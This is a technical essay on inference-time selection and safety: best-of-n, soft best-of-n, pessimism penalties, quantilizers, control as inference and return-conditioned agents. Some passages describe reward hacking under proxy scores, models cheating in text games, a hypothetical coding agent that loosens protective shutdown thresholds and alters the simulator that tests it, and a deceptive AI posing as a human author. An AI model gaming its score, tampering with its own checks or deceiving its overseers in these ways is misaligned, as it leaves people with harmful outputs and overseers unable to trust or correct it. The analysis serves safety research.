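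Particle filters that work without a trained reward model face the same risk. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes a filter guided by the language model's own uncertainty, which is a noisier signal than a trained reward model. A brief drop in uncertainty could make every particle follow the same flawed line of reasoning, so this filter also adjusts its weights to preserve alternatives.

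### How accurate the guidance has to be

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, ask when an approximate reward model is good enough to guide a particle filter. The filter is meant to sample from the base distribution reweighted by a reward for the complete solution. Nobody can calculate exactly how well each partial solution will turn out, so the filter uses an estimate, V̂.

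A perfect estimate would be consistent from one step to the next, because the value of a partial solution equals the average value of its possible extensions. The Bellman error ε measures the departure from this rule. At every step, V̂ may differ from the average of V̂ over the next step by a factor of at most 1 + ε. Zhu and Lu also assume that adding one step never changes V̂ by more than a factor of L. For a solution of T steps, the filter's output is then within δ of the target distribution if the number of particles is at least

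L⁶ × T × (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ).

Here δ is the largest difference in the probability of any event. With T = 20, L = 2 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 6,400 particles for perfect estimates, about 1.7 million for a Bellman error of 5%, and nearly seven trillion for 20%. If the solution is twice as long, an error of 5% requires about 1.2 billion particles, but halving the error to 2.5% reduces this to about four million. The required computation therefore grows exponentially with the length of the solution unless the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T. These particle counts are sufficient but not necessary, and a filter with 64 particles can still be useful.

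Zhu and Lu also prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws next steps and queries V̂ needs time that grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3), so no algorithm of this kind can avoid the exponential growth.

The theory allows for errors in the guidance along the way, but it assumes that the reward for the complete solution is exact. If that reward counts leaving a parcel with the porter as a delivery, adding particles only makes the courier sample more accurately from a distribution that contains that mistake. Even with accurate guidance, a particle filter would settle at abandoning 6.25% of the parcels, the same as exact conditioning.

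### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and returns output i with probability proportional to exp(λ × score of i). At λ = 0 each output is equally likely, which is the same as drawing once from the base distribution. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Suppose nine of ten candidates are sound and score 0.6, while the tenth exploits a loophole and scores 0.9. Best-of-10 always returns the tenth. Soft best-of-10 returns it 33% of the time at λ = 5 and 13% at λ = 1.

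Khalaf and colleagues propose setting λ with a procedure called HedgeTune, which replaces each score with its percentile rank, then looks for the λ at which the covariance between true quality and rank falls to zero among the outputs the system would return. While the covariance is positive, higher-ranked outputs are better on average, so stronger selection helps, but once it turns negative, stronger selection makes the output worse. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) models training language models on human feedback as exponential tilting and reaches the related conclusion that tilting towards a learned reward can amplify the reward's errors when it is misaligned with true quality.

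The procedure can also choose n for ordinary best-of-n or for a variant called best-of-Poisson, in which the number of draws is one plus a Poisson random number. If the scores are uniformly distributed, this variant is almost identical to exponential tilting, with a gap in KL divergence of at most 0.007 at the same average score. It can increase an output's probability by at most a factor equal to the average number of draws, so a version of the best-of-n bound still holds.

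In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the score misleading only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more draws, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ had about 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They then trained small proxy reward models on the preferences of a larger one, which they used as the true reward. Some of the proxies led to reward hacking, in which the true reward rose and then fell, and tuning λ let soft best-of-n reach the peak without the decline. When a proxy was at odds with the true reward throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the score.

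Stopping ordinary best-of-n at the right n also avoided the decline, so the final choice did not have to be random. Tuning either method requires measurements of true quality, perhaps from a reward model that uses more compute, and those measurements could be wrong in the same way as the score. The measurements also describe average quality, so a harmful output too rare to appear in the calibration sample does not affect λ.

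### Lowering the score of unfamiliar outputs

The rival remedy is pessimism, which scores an option by a cautious estimate of its value when evidence about it is poor. A reward model is most likely to be wrong about outputs unlike those in its training data, so a cautious system lowers their scores. Smith and Winkler similarly advise correcting estimates for their likely errors before maximising.

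Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that best-of-n can be suboptimal and present an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, with a guarantee of optimality. It applies pessimism to the whole distribution of outputs by penalising the chi-squared divergence from the base distribution. A short calculation shows why this measure suits the problem. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on ordinary outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on outputs from a lottery π is at most

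ε × √(the sum over actions of π(a)² / p(a)).

The sum under the root is one plus the chi-squared divergence, so a penalty on that divergence limits how much the reward model's errors can grow under selection. The best lottery under such a penalty gives each action a probability proportional to p(a) × (s(a) − c), and zero to any action that scores below the cut-off c. Above the cut-off, an action's probability relative to p(a) rises linearly with its score, rather than exponentially as under tilting.

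Limiting the chi-squared divergence also protects better against rare disasters than limiting the KL divergence. If the disastrous action has a base probability of one in a million, an agent under a KL limit could take it about 20% of the time. An agent limited to a chi-squared divergence of 9, the value for a 10% quantilizer, could take it at most about 0.3% of the time. That is still far more often than the quantilizer itself could.

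Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this approach, which Block helped develop, too conservative. According to them, its performance doesn't decline as n grows, but it struggles to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n. It discourages all unusual outputs equally, including those the reward model scores correctly.

Their alternative, which they call caution, adjusts each output's score separately. They train a small neural network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the language model. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike those it trained on, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The system then takes the answer with the highest value of

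score − λ × prediction error.

Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They then tested it on new GSM8K problems, on the harder MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the best accuracy at any number of samples, then the accuracy at 512.

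| Rule for choosing the answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Highest score after the penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Most familiar, ignoring the score | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The first row shows clear reward hacking on real tasks, especially on BigBench-Hard, where accuracy fell by nine-tenths. The penalty nearly removed the decline on GSM8K, although Yu and colleagues overstate the result when they write that performance improved with every increase in n. On the two harder tests, the system did best without the reward model.

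The method worked only when the predictor learned from the reward model's own features. When it learned from a random network's features instead, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 draws never exceeded 74.9%. The larger predictors had about half the error of the small ones but gave slightly worse results, apparently because they also predicted unfamiliar answers well.

The system may not have been detecting faulty reasoning. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer that the reward model scored highest was verbose, wrong and not in the requested format, while the most familiar answer was short, correct and in the right format. The accuracy on MATH-500 is also surprisingly low, given that Puri and colleagues report 26.8% for a smaller Llama model with greedy decoding. If the grader rejected many answers for their format, part of the benefit of familiarity may have come from avoiding those answers.

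Penalising unfamiliar plans would not stop the courier from using its loophole either. Leaving the parcel with the porter is the most common way of meeting the constraints in the logs, so a predictor trained on those logs would assign it a high probability, and it would incur little penalty. A new and better route would be penalised more. The penalty works against loopholes that are rare in ordinary behaviour, and sampling works under the same condition.

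### Randomness, closeness or pessimism?

Each of these methods changes several things at once, so its success does not show which change helped. Soft best-of-n, for instance, both adds randomness and stays closer to the base distribution. The comparison is cleaner in the example where the top 5% of outputs are worthless, because the best setting of each rule can be calculated exactly.

| Rule | Average true quality |
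|---|---|
| Highest-scoring output of all | 0 |
| One draw from the base distribution | 0.45 |
| Exponential tilting by percentile rank, β about 4.5 | 0.59 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.62 |
| Quantilizer, q about 0.31 | 0.69 |
| The output just below the 95th percentile | about 0.95 |

Every rule that selects within a limit beats both extremes. The best rule is deterministic, but it requires the designer to know exactly where the score fails. The quantilizer does better than tilting because tilting gives the most weight to the top of the ranking, where this score is worthless. A designer who doesn't know where the score fails has a reason to spread the choice across candidates. But the benefit comes from not concentrating on the top of the ranking, and best-of-4 achieves much of it even though it always takes the highest-scoring of its four candidates.

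The experiments are consistent with this. Caution always selects the candidate with the highest adjusted score, and it removed most of the reward hacking on GSM8K. Best-of-n avoided the decline when it stopped at the right number of draws. When the score was the model's own probability, the deterministic search that Talwar and colleagues tested nearly matched Power-SMC. Puri and colleagues have the best evidence for random resampling, but they did not compare their filter with a version that replaces the random step with a deterministic one at the same strength of selection, which would show how much randomness contributes.

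The evidence for limiting selection is stronger. Keeping n small, flattening the resampling probabilities and lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers all reduce the influence of the scores that are most likely to be wrong. But staying close to the base distribution is not enough, as Gao and colleagues found with the KL penalty, and it also matters which outputs a method holds back.

Accuracy in mathematics also does not measure safety. Every wrong answer on a maths test counts the same, but one harmful action can outweigh thousands of useful ones. A system could raise its MATH500 score from 65.7% to 74.4% while a harmful kind of output rose from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, and the score would not reflect that increase.

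## Does conditioning on success favour lucky gambles?

A maths answer is right or wrong as soon as a model writes it, but the result of an action in the world often also depends on chance. This is the basis of the "wishful thinking" objection that one respondent raised against the LessWrong proposal to condition a model on people's constraints and sample an action. When an agent conditions on a good result, it updates its beliefs about both its own action and the luck that follows. A gamble can then look attractive because the agent has in effect assumed it will win.

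### A worked example

Suppose an agent has two actions with equal base probabilities. Action A always pays 6. Action B pays 10 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is 3. If the agent applies exponential tilting to outcomes with β = 1, each outcome's weight is its probability times exp(payoff). The total weights, leaving out the factor of 0.5 that both actions share, are

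A: exp(6) = 403

B: 0.3 × exp(10) + 0.7 × exp(0) = 6,609.

The agent therefore picks B 94% of the time. Under the tilted distribution, B has a more than 99.9% chance of winning when the agent picks it, but its actual chance is still only 30%. If the agent instead weights each action by exp(expected payoff), A's weight is exp(6) ≈ 403 and B's is exp(3) ≈ 20, so the agent picks A 95% of the time.

| Rule | Chance of picking A | Average payoff |
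|---|---|---|
| Sample from the base distribution | 50% | 4.50 |
| Sample after weighting outcomes by exp(payoff) | 6% | 3.17 |
| Take the most probable action and outcome after that weighting | 0% | 3.00 |
| Sample after weighting actions by exp(expected payoff) | 95% | 5.86 |
| Take the action with the highest expected payoff | 100% | 6.00 |

The agent does worse when it weights the outcomes than when it ignores the payoffs. Random choice does not cause this, since MAP selection picks "B, and it wins" every time and does even worse.

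Weaker selection doesn't solve the problem either. B is more likely than A whenever β is above about 0.26, and below that the tilting has little effect. No value of β gives A a probability above about 55%.

Weighting outcomes also makes the agent almost ignore disasters. Suppose a third action pays 7 with probability 0.99 and otherwise loses a million, for an expected payoff of about −10,000. Its weight is 0.99 × exp(7) ≈ 1,086, because exp(−1,000,000) is practically zero. In a choice between this action and A, the agent picks this action 73% of the time, and would do so just as often if the loss were a billion.

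The objection is weaker when success is a yes-or-no outcome. Conditioning on success multiplies each action's base probability by its chance of succeeding. If success means a payoff of at least 6, the agent picks A 77% of the time (1 / 1.3). If success requires a higher payoff than any reliable action can deliver, the agent can only pick gambles. For example, if success means a payoff of 10, it always picks B, because A can never reach 10.

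### An average inside every choice

To avoid favouring lucky gambles, the agent has to average over luck before it applies the exponential. An inner calculation works out each action's expected payoff using the true probabilities of the outcomes, and an outer calculation then compares the actions.

When a plan has several steps, the expected payoff of today's action depends on what the agent will do tomorrow, which depends on tomorrow's expected payoffs, and so on to the end of the plan. With two actions and two outcomes at every step, there are about a million possible sequences after ten steps and a trillion after twenty. Dynamic programming reduces the work by working backwards from the last step and storing one value for each situation. If only 1,000 situations are possible, ten steps take about 40,000 small calculations. But a robot with a camera or a language model with a long text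 rarely encounters exactly the same situation twice, so practical systems have to use learned estimates of these values.

Estimating each action's average payoff from only a few simulations brings the wishful thinking back, because the exponential gives a lucky average far more weight than an unlucky one. Suppose an algorithm draws many candidate actions and weights each by exp(average simulated payoff). With one simulation per candidate, it picks B 94% of the time, exactly as if it had weighted the outcomes. This falls to 84% with two simulations, 34% with five, 14% with ten and 5% with a hundred.

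Tolpin and Dobkin identify a similar mistake in a published method for planning pursuits, which uses a single sample of the other agent's behaviour instead of nested conditioning. They illustrate it with a version of their fable in which Alice wants to avoid Bob, who goes to the first bar 55% of the time. She should always go to the second bar, which avoids him 55% of the time. The method sends her there only 55% of the time and predicts that she will always avoid him, as though she could see where he had gone. She would actually avoid him 50.5% of the time.

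### Holding the world fixed

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains the fault and gives a repair. In this approach, often called control as inference, the model contains a yes-or-no variable for every step, and the probability of "yes" is proportional to exp(reward). The agent conditions on every variable being "yes" and infers its actions. Working backwards from the end, this gives action a in situation s the value

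Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log of the average of exp(V(s′)),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and V(s′) is its value. One very good next situation can dominate this average even if it is unlikely and the likely ones are terrible. In the example, B's value is log 6,609 = 8.8, while A's is 6.

On Levine's interpretation, the agent behaves as though it could influence the environment, subject to a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the probabilities it assumes and the true ones. Treating a 30% chance of winning 10 as a certainty incurs a penalty of log(1 / 0.3) ≈ 1.2, so the agent values the gamble at about 10 − 1.2 = 8.8. By the same calculation, it values a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 20 at about 20 − 6.9 = 13.1, although the expected payoff is 0.02.

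The repair takes this imaginary influence away. The agent still looks for a distribution over trajectories that is as close as possible to the reward-weighted one, but it may change only the probabilities of its own actions. The probabilities of what the environment does next have to stay at their true values. The solution is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the average of V(s′)

V(s) = log of the sum over actions of exp(Q(s, a)),

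and the agent takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The first line now takes an ordinary average over luck, and the exponential applies only to the agent's own choices. For the two actions in the example, this gives A 95%. Levine assumes a flat prior over actions, but notes that a designer can build any other prior, such as a learned base distribution, into the rewards.

The repair has become standard. *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, also from 2018, uses it, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the optimism as an artefact of exact inference. But the repaired agent no longer simply conditions on success, so a programmer who declares success as an observation and runs general-purpose inference software still gets an agent that favours lucky gambles.

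One argument for sampling is that drawing from a conditioned model avoids the work of finding the best action. The repair weakens this argument, because the repaired sampler has to estimate the expected value of every action it might take and could then choose the action with the highest estimate. In the example, that would raise its average payoff from 5.86 to 6. The remaining argument for sampling is that the estimates may be wrong.

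### Which kind of inference is planning?

Researchers use "planning as inference" to mean several different calculations. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) puts them into a common form. Each is a search for the distribution over actions and situations that maximises an average log-weight plus an entropy term. The log-weight comes from the rewards and the environment's probabilities. The calculations differ only in which uncertainty the entropy term counts.

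Suppose the courier robot can go to the stairs or to the lifts. If it takes the stairs, it delivers the parcel on time on 60% of days. One of the two lifts works each day, at random, and the robot can see which one when it reaches them. If it takes the working lift, it always delivers on time. The table shows the chance of success that each kind of inference assigns to the two choices.

| Kind of inference | Uncertainty that the entropy term counts | Lifts | Stairs |
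|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, with a flat prior over actions | Both the situations and the agent's own actions, minus a constant | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| MAP | None | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Marginal MAP | The situations, once the whole sequence of actions is fixed | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Planning | The next situation, given the current one and the action taken | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The robot should go to the lifts and take the one that works, but only planning gives that choice its true value. Marginal inference evaluates the first move as though the robot will choose a lift at random. MAP inference compares individual sequences of events, and the best one involving the lifts ("the left lift works and the robot takes it") has a probability of only a half. Marginal MAP averages over chance outcomes, but it commits to a lift before the robot has seen them. Its entropy term in effect penalises the agent for letting its actions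 depend on what it sees. Here the penalty is log 2, which exactly halves the value of the lifts.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference assign the same value in a deterministic environment, where there is nothing to react to. They also generated 5,000 small problems with varying amounts of randomness. When the randomness was high, their approximate version of planning inference did better than even exact versions of the other kinds of inference, but exact MAP and marginal MAP did better when it was low. On six sets of tasks from a 2011 planning competition, approximate planning inference had a clear advantage over a strong planner based on marginal MAP in the two most random sets. In a task built to show the difference, the marginal MAP planner gave up reward to avoid situations where it would have to react, and scored 0.33 against 1 for planning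 inference.

Planning in this sense doesn't cure wishful thinking by itself. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues define its objective with a risk parameter λ, as the highest value that any policy can achieve for

(1/λ) × log of the average of exp(λ × total reward).

At λ = 1 this still gives B a value of 8.8 and A a value of 6. These values approach the expected rewards only as λ approaches zero. So an agent needs both the right kind of inference to react to events and a very small λ to keep it from seeking out gambles.

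### Agents trained to achieve a requested return

The same fault appeared in systems that learn to act from recorded trajectories. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer, the kind of network used for language models, to predict each action from past states, past actions and the return, which is the total reward still to come in that record. An operator then requests a high return. The system matched or beat strong reinforcement-learning methods on Atari games and simulated robots. An operator can make the same kind of request with Decision Diffuser.

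By Bayes' rule, a system that has learned the records perfectly chooses action a in state s with probability

p(a | s) × P(return g | s, a) / P(return g | s),

where g is the requested return. If the records contain equal numbers of As and Bs, a request for 10 makes the agent choose B every time, for an average of 3. A request for 6 makes it choose A and gets exactly 6. An operator who asks for less can therefore get more, but has to know in advance what a reliable action can achieve.

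*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme case. One action always gives a reward of 0.99, and the other gives 1 with a 1% chance and 0 otherwise. An agent conditioned on a return of 1 takes the second action every time and averages 0.01. More data doesn't help, because the agent has already learned correctly that only the second action produces a return of 1.

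They also show that choosing the requested return carefully is sometimes not enough. Suppose the better of two actions returns 1 with probability 0.9 but makes up only 10% of the records, while the worse one returns 1 with probability 0.1 and makes up the rest. Successful records then contain both equally often, since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1. An agent that requests 1 therefore picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, when always taking the better action would average 0.9. The only other return it could request is 0. The agent does badly because the worse action dominates its base distribution and conditioning on success only partly corrects this, even though neither action offers a rare, large return.

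Their main theorem limits the gap between the requested and the achieved return. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²,

where H is the number of steps, ε is the largest chance that the environment does something other than its usual response at any step, and α is the fraction of recorded trajectories with the requested return. The agent must also lower its request as it collects rewards. For ten steps, with ε at 0.1%, the gap is at most 1.2 if a tenth of the records achieved the request. If only one in a thousand did, the formula gives about 100, which is useless because the return cannot exceed 10. The factor 1/α is the same multiplier that limits harm under ordinary conditioning. Unusual events occur in at most a fraction εH of the records, but selecting a rare return can make them up to 1/α times as common among the records that the agent imitates.

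### Taking luck out of the request

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) prove in *You Can't Count on Luck* that, with unlimited data, a return-conditioned agent can reliably meet exactly the requests that give no information about the environment's response beyond what the agent's history and actions already reveal. "Choose A" is such a request, but "Receive 10" is not, because knowing that the agent received 10 reveals that the gamble won.

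Their method, ESPER, sorts recorded trajectories into clusters. It trains the clustering against a second network that predicts the next state, and penalises any cluster label that helps the prediction. A label can then describe how the agent behaved but not how lucky it was. ESPER replaces each trajectory's return with its cluster's average and trains the agent on those averages. In the gamble, the B trajectories would all be assigned a return of about 3, whether they won or lost. ESPER thus computes the missing inner average by grouping past records instead of simulating the future.

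The next table shows each method's best average return on three tasks, where 1 is the maximum. CQL is a reinforcement-learning method that estimates expected returns directly.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two gambles and a sure payoff of 1 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a partly random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| A simplified version of the puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

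The first row is the clearest, since an agent only had to take the sure payoff. In the game 2048, increasing the data from 5% to all of the five million recorded steps did not improve the return-conditioned agent. The Connect Four result is less certain, because this agent averaged 0.80 according to the paper's table but never more than 0.2 according to its text.

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) removes luck in a related way. In its example, an agent chooses between a 1% chance of a reward of 100 and a certain reward of 10. The method conditions the agent on a learned summary of the future, which must carry no information about later rewards or states beyond what the history and current action already give. An earlier approach limited the total information in the summary, which cannot separate skill from luck. A loose limit lets luck in, and a tight one removes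 useful information about the agent's own behaviour. To act, the new system draws K summaries, estimates the expected return of each, and uses the one with the highest estimate.

They prove that the expected return of the resulting behaviour equals the estimate if the records reflect the environment's true probabilities and training introduces no errors. The method therefore avoids wishful thinking. Its final choice is a form of best-of-n with expected return as the score, so best-of-n's limit on selection also applies if the system draws its summaries as often as they occur in the records.

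In tests on the bad-habit example, the method came close to the best possible payoff at every setting, while return-conditioning did not favour either action. On a slippery grid, where the agent often slides sideways, the method did no better than Decision Transformer when the records came from a nearly expert player, but did better when the records were poor.

More recent work has widened what an operator can request. *DT-JEPA* (2026) describes extensions from returns to future states and other features of a trajectory. A request for a future state has the same weakness if reaching that state depends partly on chance. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the Bayes formula with several totals at once. If one of these is the number of accidents, a request for zero accidents can favour actions that avoided them in the records only by luck.

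According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central limitation of Decision Transformers is that they cannot reliably join the good first half of one trajectory to the good second half of another. This problem is separate from luck, since Brandfonbrener and colleagues had shown that it can occur without any randomness. Dichotomy of Control does not fix it. The 2022 experiments on luck used small agents in games and simulations, so they show that conditioning on success can favour lucky gambles, but not how often a large language-model agent would gamble when told to succeed.

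### Constraints on actions and constraints on outcomes

Whether conditioning leads to wishful thinking depends on what the constraint is about. Suppose half of the courier's routes cross a loading bay, where a forklift hits the robot 20% of the time, and the other half use a corridor where nothing hits it. The base distribution therefore has a collision rate of 10%.

"Stay out of the loading bay" is a constraint on the robot's own actions. Conditioning on it removes the bay routes, and the collisions stop. "Do not get hit" is a constraint on the outcome, and conditioning on it leaves the bay routes with a probability of

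0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44%.

The conditioned model predicts that the robot never gets hit, but in the building the robot still gets hit 8.9% of the time, only slightly less often than without conditioning.

An engineer can turn the second constraint into one on actions by allowing only plans whose chance of a collision is below a threshold, such as 1%. Calculating that chance for each plan still requires the inner average. Removing forbidden actions at each decision is also safer than conditioning a whole imagined trajectory on never taking them. If the robot enters the bay only when the corridor is blocked, conditioning the whole trajectory on staying out makes it plan as if the corridor will be clear.

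Language models can make the same mistake when they plan by writing imagined conversations. A system that keeps the conversations that end well will favour those in which the other person happens to agree. It should simulate many replies to each message it might send, and judge the message by the average result.

Outcome constraints become more dangerous when an agent replans after bad luck. At the start of the job, conditioning on the noon deadline multiplies the probability of any of the courier's plans by at most 1.56. Suppose a lift then jams and delays the robot until five minutes to noon. Perhaps only one in a thousand of its usual plans from there would still be on time, and all of those involve racing through the loading bay. Conditioning on success now multiplies the probability of those plans by a thousand, so the robot races through the bay every time. The limit of 1.56 applied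 only to the first decision, so the robot also needs a rule for accepting that it will be late.

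## Is the model's ordinary behaviour safe enough to sample from?

A quantilizer limits expected harm to a fixed multiple of what its base distribution would cause. A tenfold increase may be tolerable if ordinary behaviour under the model causes a disaster once in a billion decisions, but if the rate is one in fifty, sampling is dangerous even without selection. The usual reason for trusting the base distribution, given in the LessWrong post *when to use quantilization*, is that teachers may leave some failures out of the stated reward but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Without this assumption, according to the post, nobody can guarantee good performance.

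The assumption fails for the courier's logs. Robots left parcels with a porter in 4% of the records, and the engineer still didn't forbid it, perhaps because porters in other buildings pass parcels on. An action that was harmless where the records were collected can be harmful where the agent works, and the records alone won't show this.

### What one draw can do

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a language model on human writing, then prompting it to write as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. One sample is about as capable and as safe as a random good person. It is very unlikely to be a plan for taking over the world or to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in human writing. Even one sample carries some risk, because the model might write as someone who mistakenly believes they are good.

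Prompting the model to write as an extremely capable person improves the output but creates new dangers. The model might write as a biologist whose beneficial invention also makes engineered pandemics more likely. If the system draws many samples and keeps only the very best, it could return the work of a biologist more able than anyone alive, or of a deceptive AI posing as one.

Suppose one in a billion texts under the model has a deceptive AI as its imagined author, and that such an author succeeds at the task half the time. The chance of getting that author then depends on how rarely the human-like texts succeed:

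| Human-like texts that succeed | Chance that a successful text comes from the deceptive author |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.05% |
| 1 in a billion | 33% |
| 1 in a trillion | 99.8% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Tests with mild selection may not help much, because adversaries that arise from a system's own optimisation appear only when that optimisation is powerful enough, as *Embedded Agency* points out.

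One reader of the essay replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of agent when the training data are safe and the task needs little selection, not to make generative models safer. The same reader thought unsafe training data were a bigger problem than the trade-off between power and safety. Another suggested feeding the model's outputs back into its training, so that its ordinary outputs gradually improve and nobody has to request a rare achievement. The essay's author worried that a gradual path could still lead from an average human to a very dangerous model. The arithmetic supports this worry. If each round keeps the better half of the outputs and the model learns them perfectly, ten rounds can make a behaviour 1,024 times as likely as it was at the start.

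Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a result that seems more favourable to sampling. They describe conditions under which simple or random behaviour is safe and catastrophe results from competence. In one example, a coding agent manages an energy grid. Random actions would almost never produce a code change that the maintainers accept, but a very capable agent scored on avoiding outages might loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator that tests its code. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a suitable score and a mild enough exponential tilting can improve on the safe starting point, though the theorem doesn't provide a way to find either.

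They start with a policy that has no information about the world or the designer's wishes, such as an untrained neural network that makes a humanoid robot fall over and lie there. A model trained on the work of grid engineers has learned how grids work, so it is no longer safe through incompetence, and its safety has to come from the habits of the engineers it imitates.

### Limits on steps and limits on plans

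A quantilizer limits how much it can increase the probability of whatever it ranks. If it ranks single steps and q is 0.5, no step becomes more than twice as likely, but a course of 20 steps can become about a million (2²⁰) times as likely.

Suppose the courier's route has 20 corners, and the robots in the logs cut each one half the time, independently. Cutting one corner saves a second, but cutting all 20 builds up so much speed that the robot can't stop at the end. A logged robot cuts all 20 about once in a million trips. If the score rewards speed and q = 0.5, a robot that quantilizes at every corner cuts all 20 on every trip, while one that quantilizes whole trips does so at most once in about 500,000 trips.

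A designer could compensate by discarding less at each step. To keep the total multiplier at two over 20 steps, q has to be about 0.966, so the robot can discard only the worst 3.4% of the base distribution each time. Longer sequences allow even less. A language model that discards just 1% of the distribution at each token can make a particular 1,000-token answer about 23,000 times as likely.

Ranking whole courses of action avoids the compounding, but a fixed course can't respond to events. To respond to them, the agent would have to rank policies. With 1,000 situations and two actions in each, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies, a number with 302 digits.

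### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control limits how much time the agent spends in each situation, relative to a reference policy such as a model of human behaviour. Z_π(s) is the share of time that policy π spends in situation s, with later time counting for less, and Z_σ(s) is the same share for the reference policy σ. Each situation has a hidden penalty of zero or more. The designer knows only that the penalty averages at most 1 under the reference policy, and chooses a weight η for it.

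The worst penalty for a policy falls entirely on the situation that the policy has made most over-represented. The agent therefore maximises

average reward − η × the largest value over situations of Z_π(s) / Z_σ(s).

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, η is 0.05, and the reference policy spends 2% of its time in the loading bay. A policy that spends 10% of its time there has a ratio of 5, provided it doesn't over-represent any other situation by more. Its deduction is 0.25, compared with 0.05 for copying the reference policy, so it has to raise the average reward by more than 0.2 to be worthwhile. If the reference policy is in some situation only a millionth of the time, a policy that spends even 1% of its time there has a ratio of 10,000 and a deduction of 500, however many ordinary-looking steps led there.

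A quantilal policy can also be computed in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. *computing an exact quantilal policy* uses a linear program whose unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each situation and the average payoff it can guarantee. The policy may have to choose actions at random, whereas an ordinary maximiser in the same setting never needs to.

However, the method assumes a finite list of situations, known probabilities for how the world responds, and penalties that are assigned to situations and add up over time. At the 20 corners, the danger depends on what the robot did earlier, so the description of each situation has to include how many corners the robot has already cut. If the danger depended on exactly which corners it had cut, the designer would need about a million descriptions by the end of the route, so the method saves little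 when harms depend on long histories.

### Many runs

Risk builds up across runs just as it does across decisions, so a one-in-10,000 chance of harm per run gives a 63% chance of at least one harm in 10,000 runs. To keep that figure below 1%, the chance per run must be about one in a million. A 10% quantilizer with no other protection therefore needs a base distribution that does harm in at most one in ten million runs.

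At most one harm in ten million tasks is a demanding standard for human behaviour. Someone who completes ten tasks a day, 250 days a year, for forty years finishes 100,000 tasks, so this rate is one harm per hundred careers. An engineer would need about 30 million harmless test draws to be 95% confident that the model meets the standard.

These figures assume that runs are independent, which may not hold for agents that remember earlier runs. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text games where a program can verify whether the model cheated. When the models kept a memory from one game to the next, cheating tended to recur once it had started. If the average rate of harm stays the same, such clustering makes a series of runs with no harm more likely, but a series with one harm is then likely to contain several. A thousand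 clean test runs by one agent with memory are also weaker evidence of safety than a thousand by fresh copies.

### Staying close to an imperfect imitator

A model learned from records only approximates the people it imitates, and an optimiser can exploit the difference. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines the common practice of training a language model by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for departing from a base model. Imitation training keeps the demonstrators' KL divergence from the base model small, and the penalty does the same for the trained agent, but the agent's divergence from the demonstrators can still be large. For example, the demonstrators might never take some action that the base model and the agent both take 0.1% of the time. The demonstrators' divergence from the base model would then be about 0.001 and the agent's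 would be zero, but the agent's divergence from the demonstrators would be infinite.

Their main theorem shows that the gap can permit extreme behaviour. It concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrators choose, weighting each by its simplicity and by how well it predicted the records. One hypothesis might be that the demonstrators act like careful couriers. Another might be that they do so until a fire alarm sounds, then do whatever earns the most reward. If no alarm has ever sounded, both fit the records equally well. The second gets less weight because it takes more bits to describe, but no amount of alarm-free data reduces its weight relative to the first.

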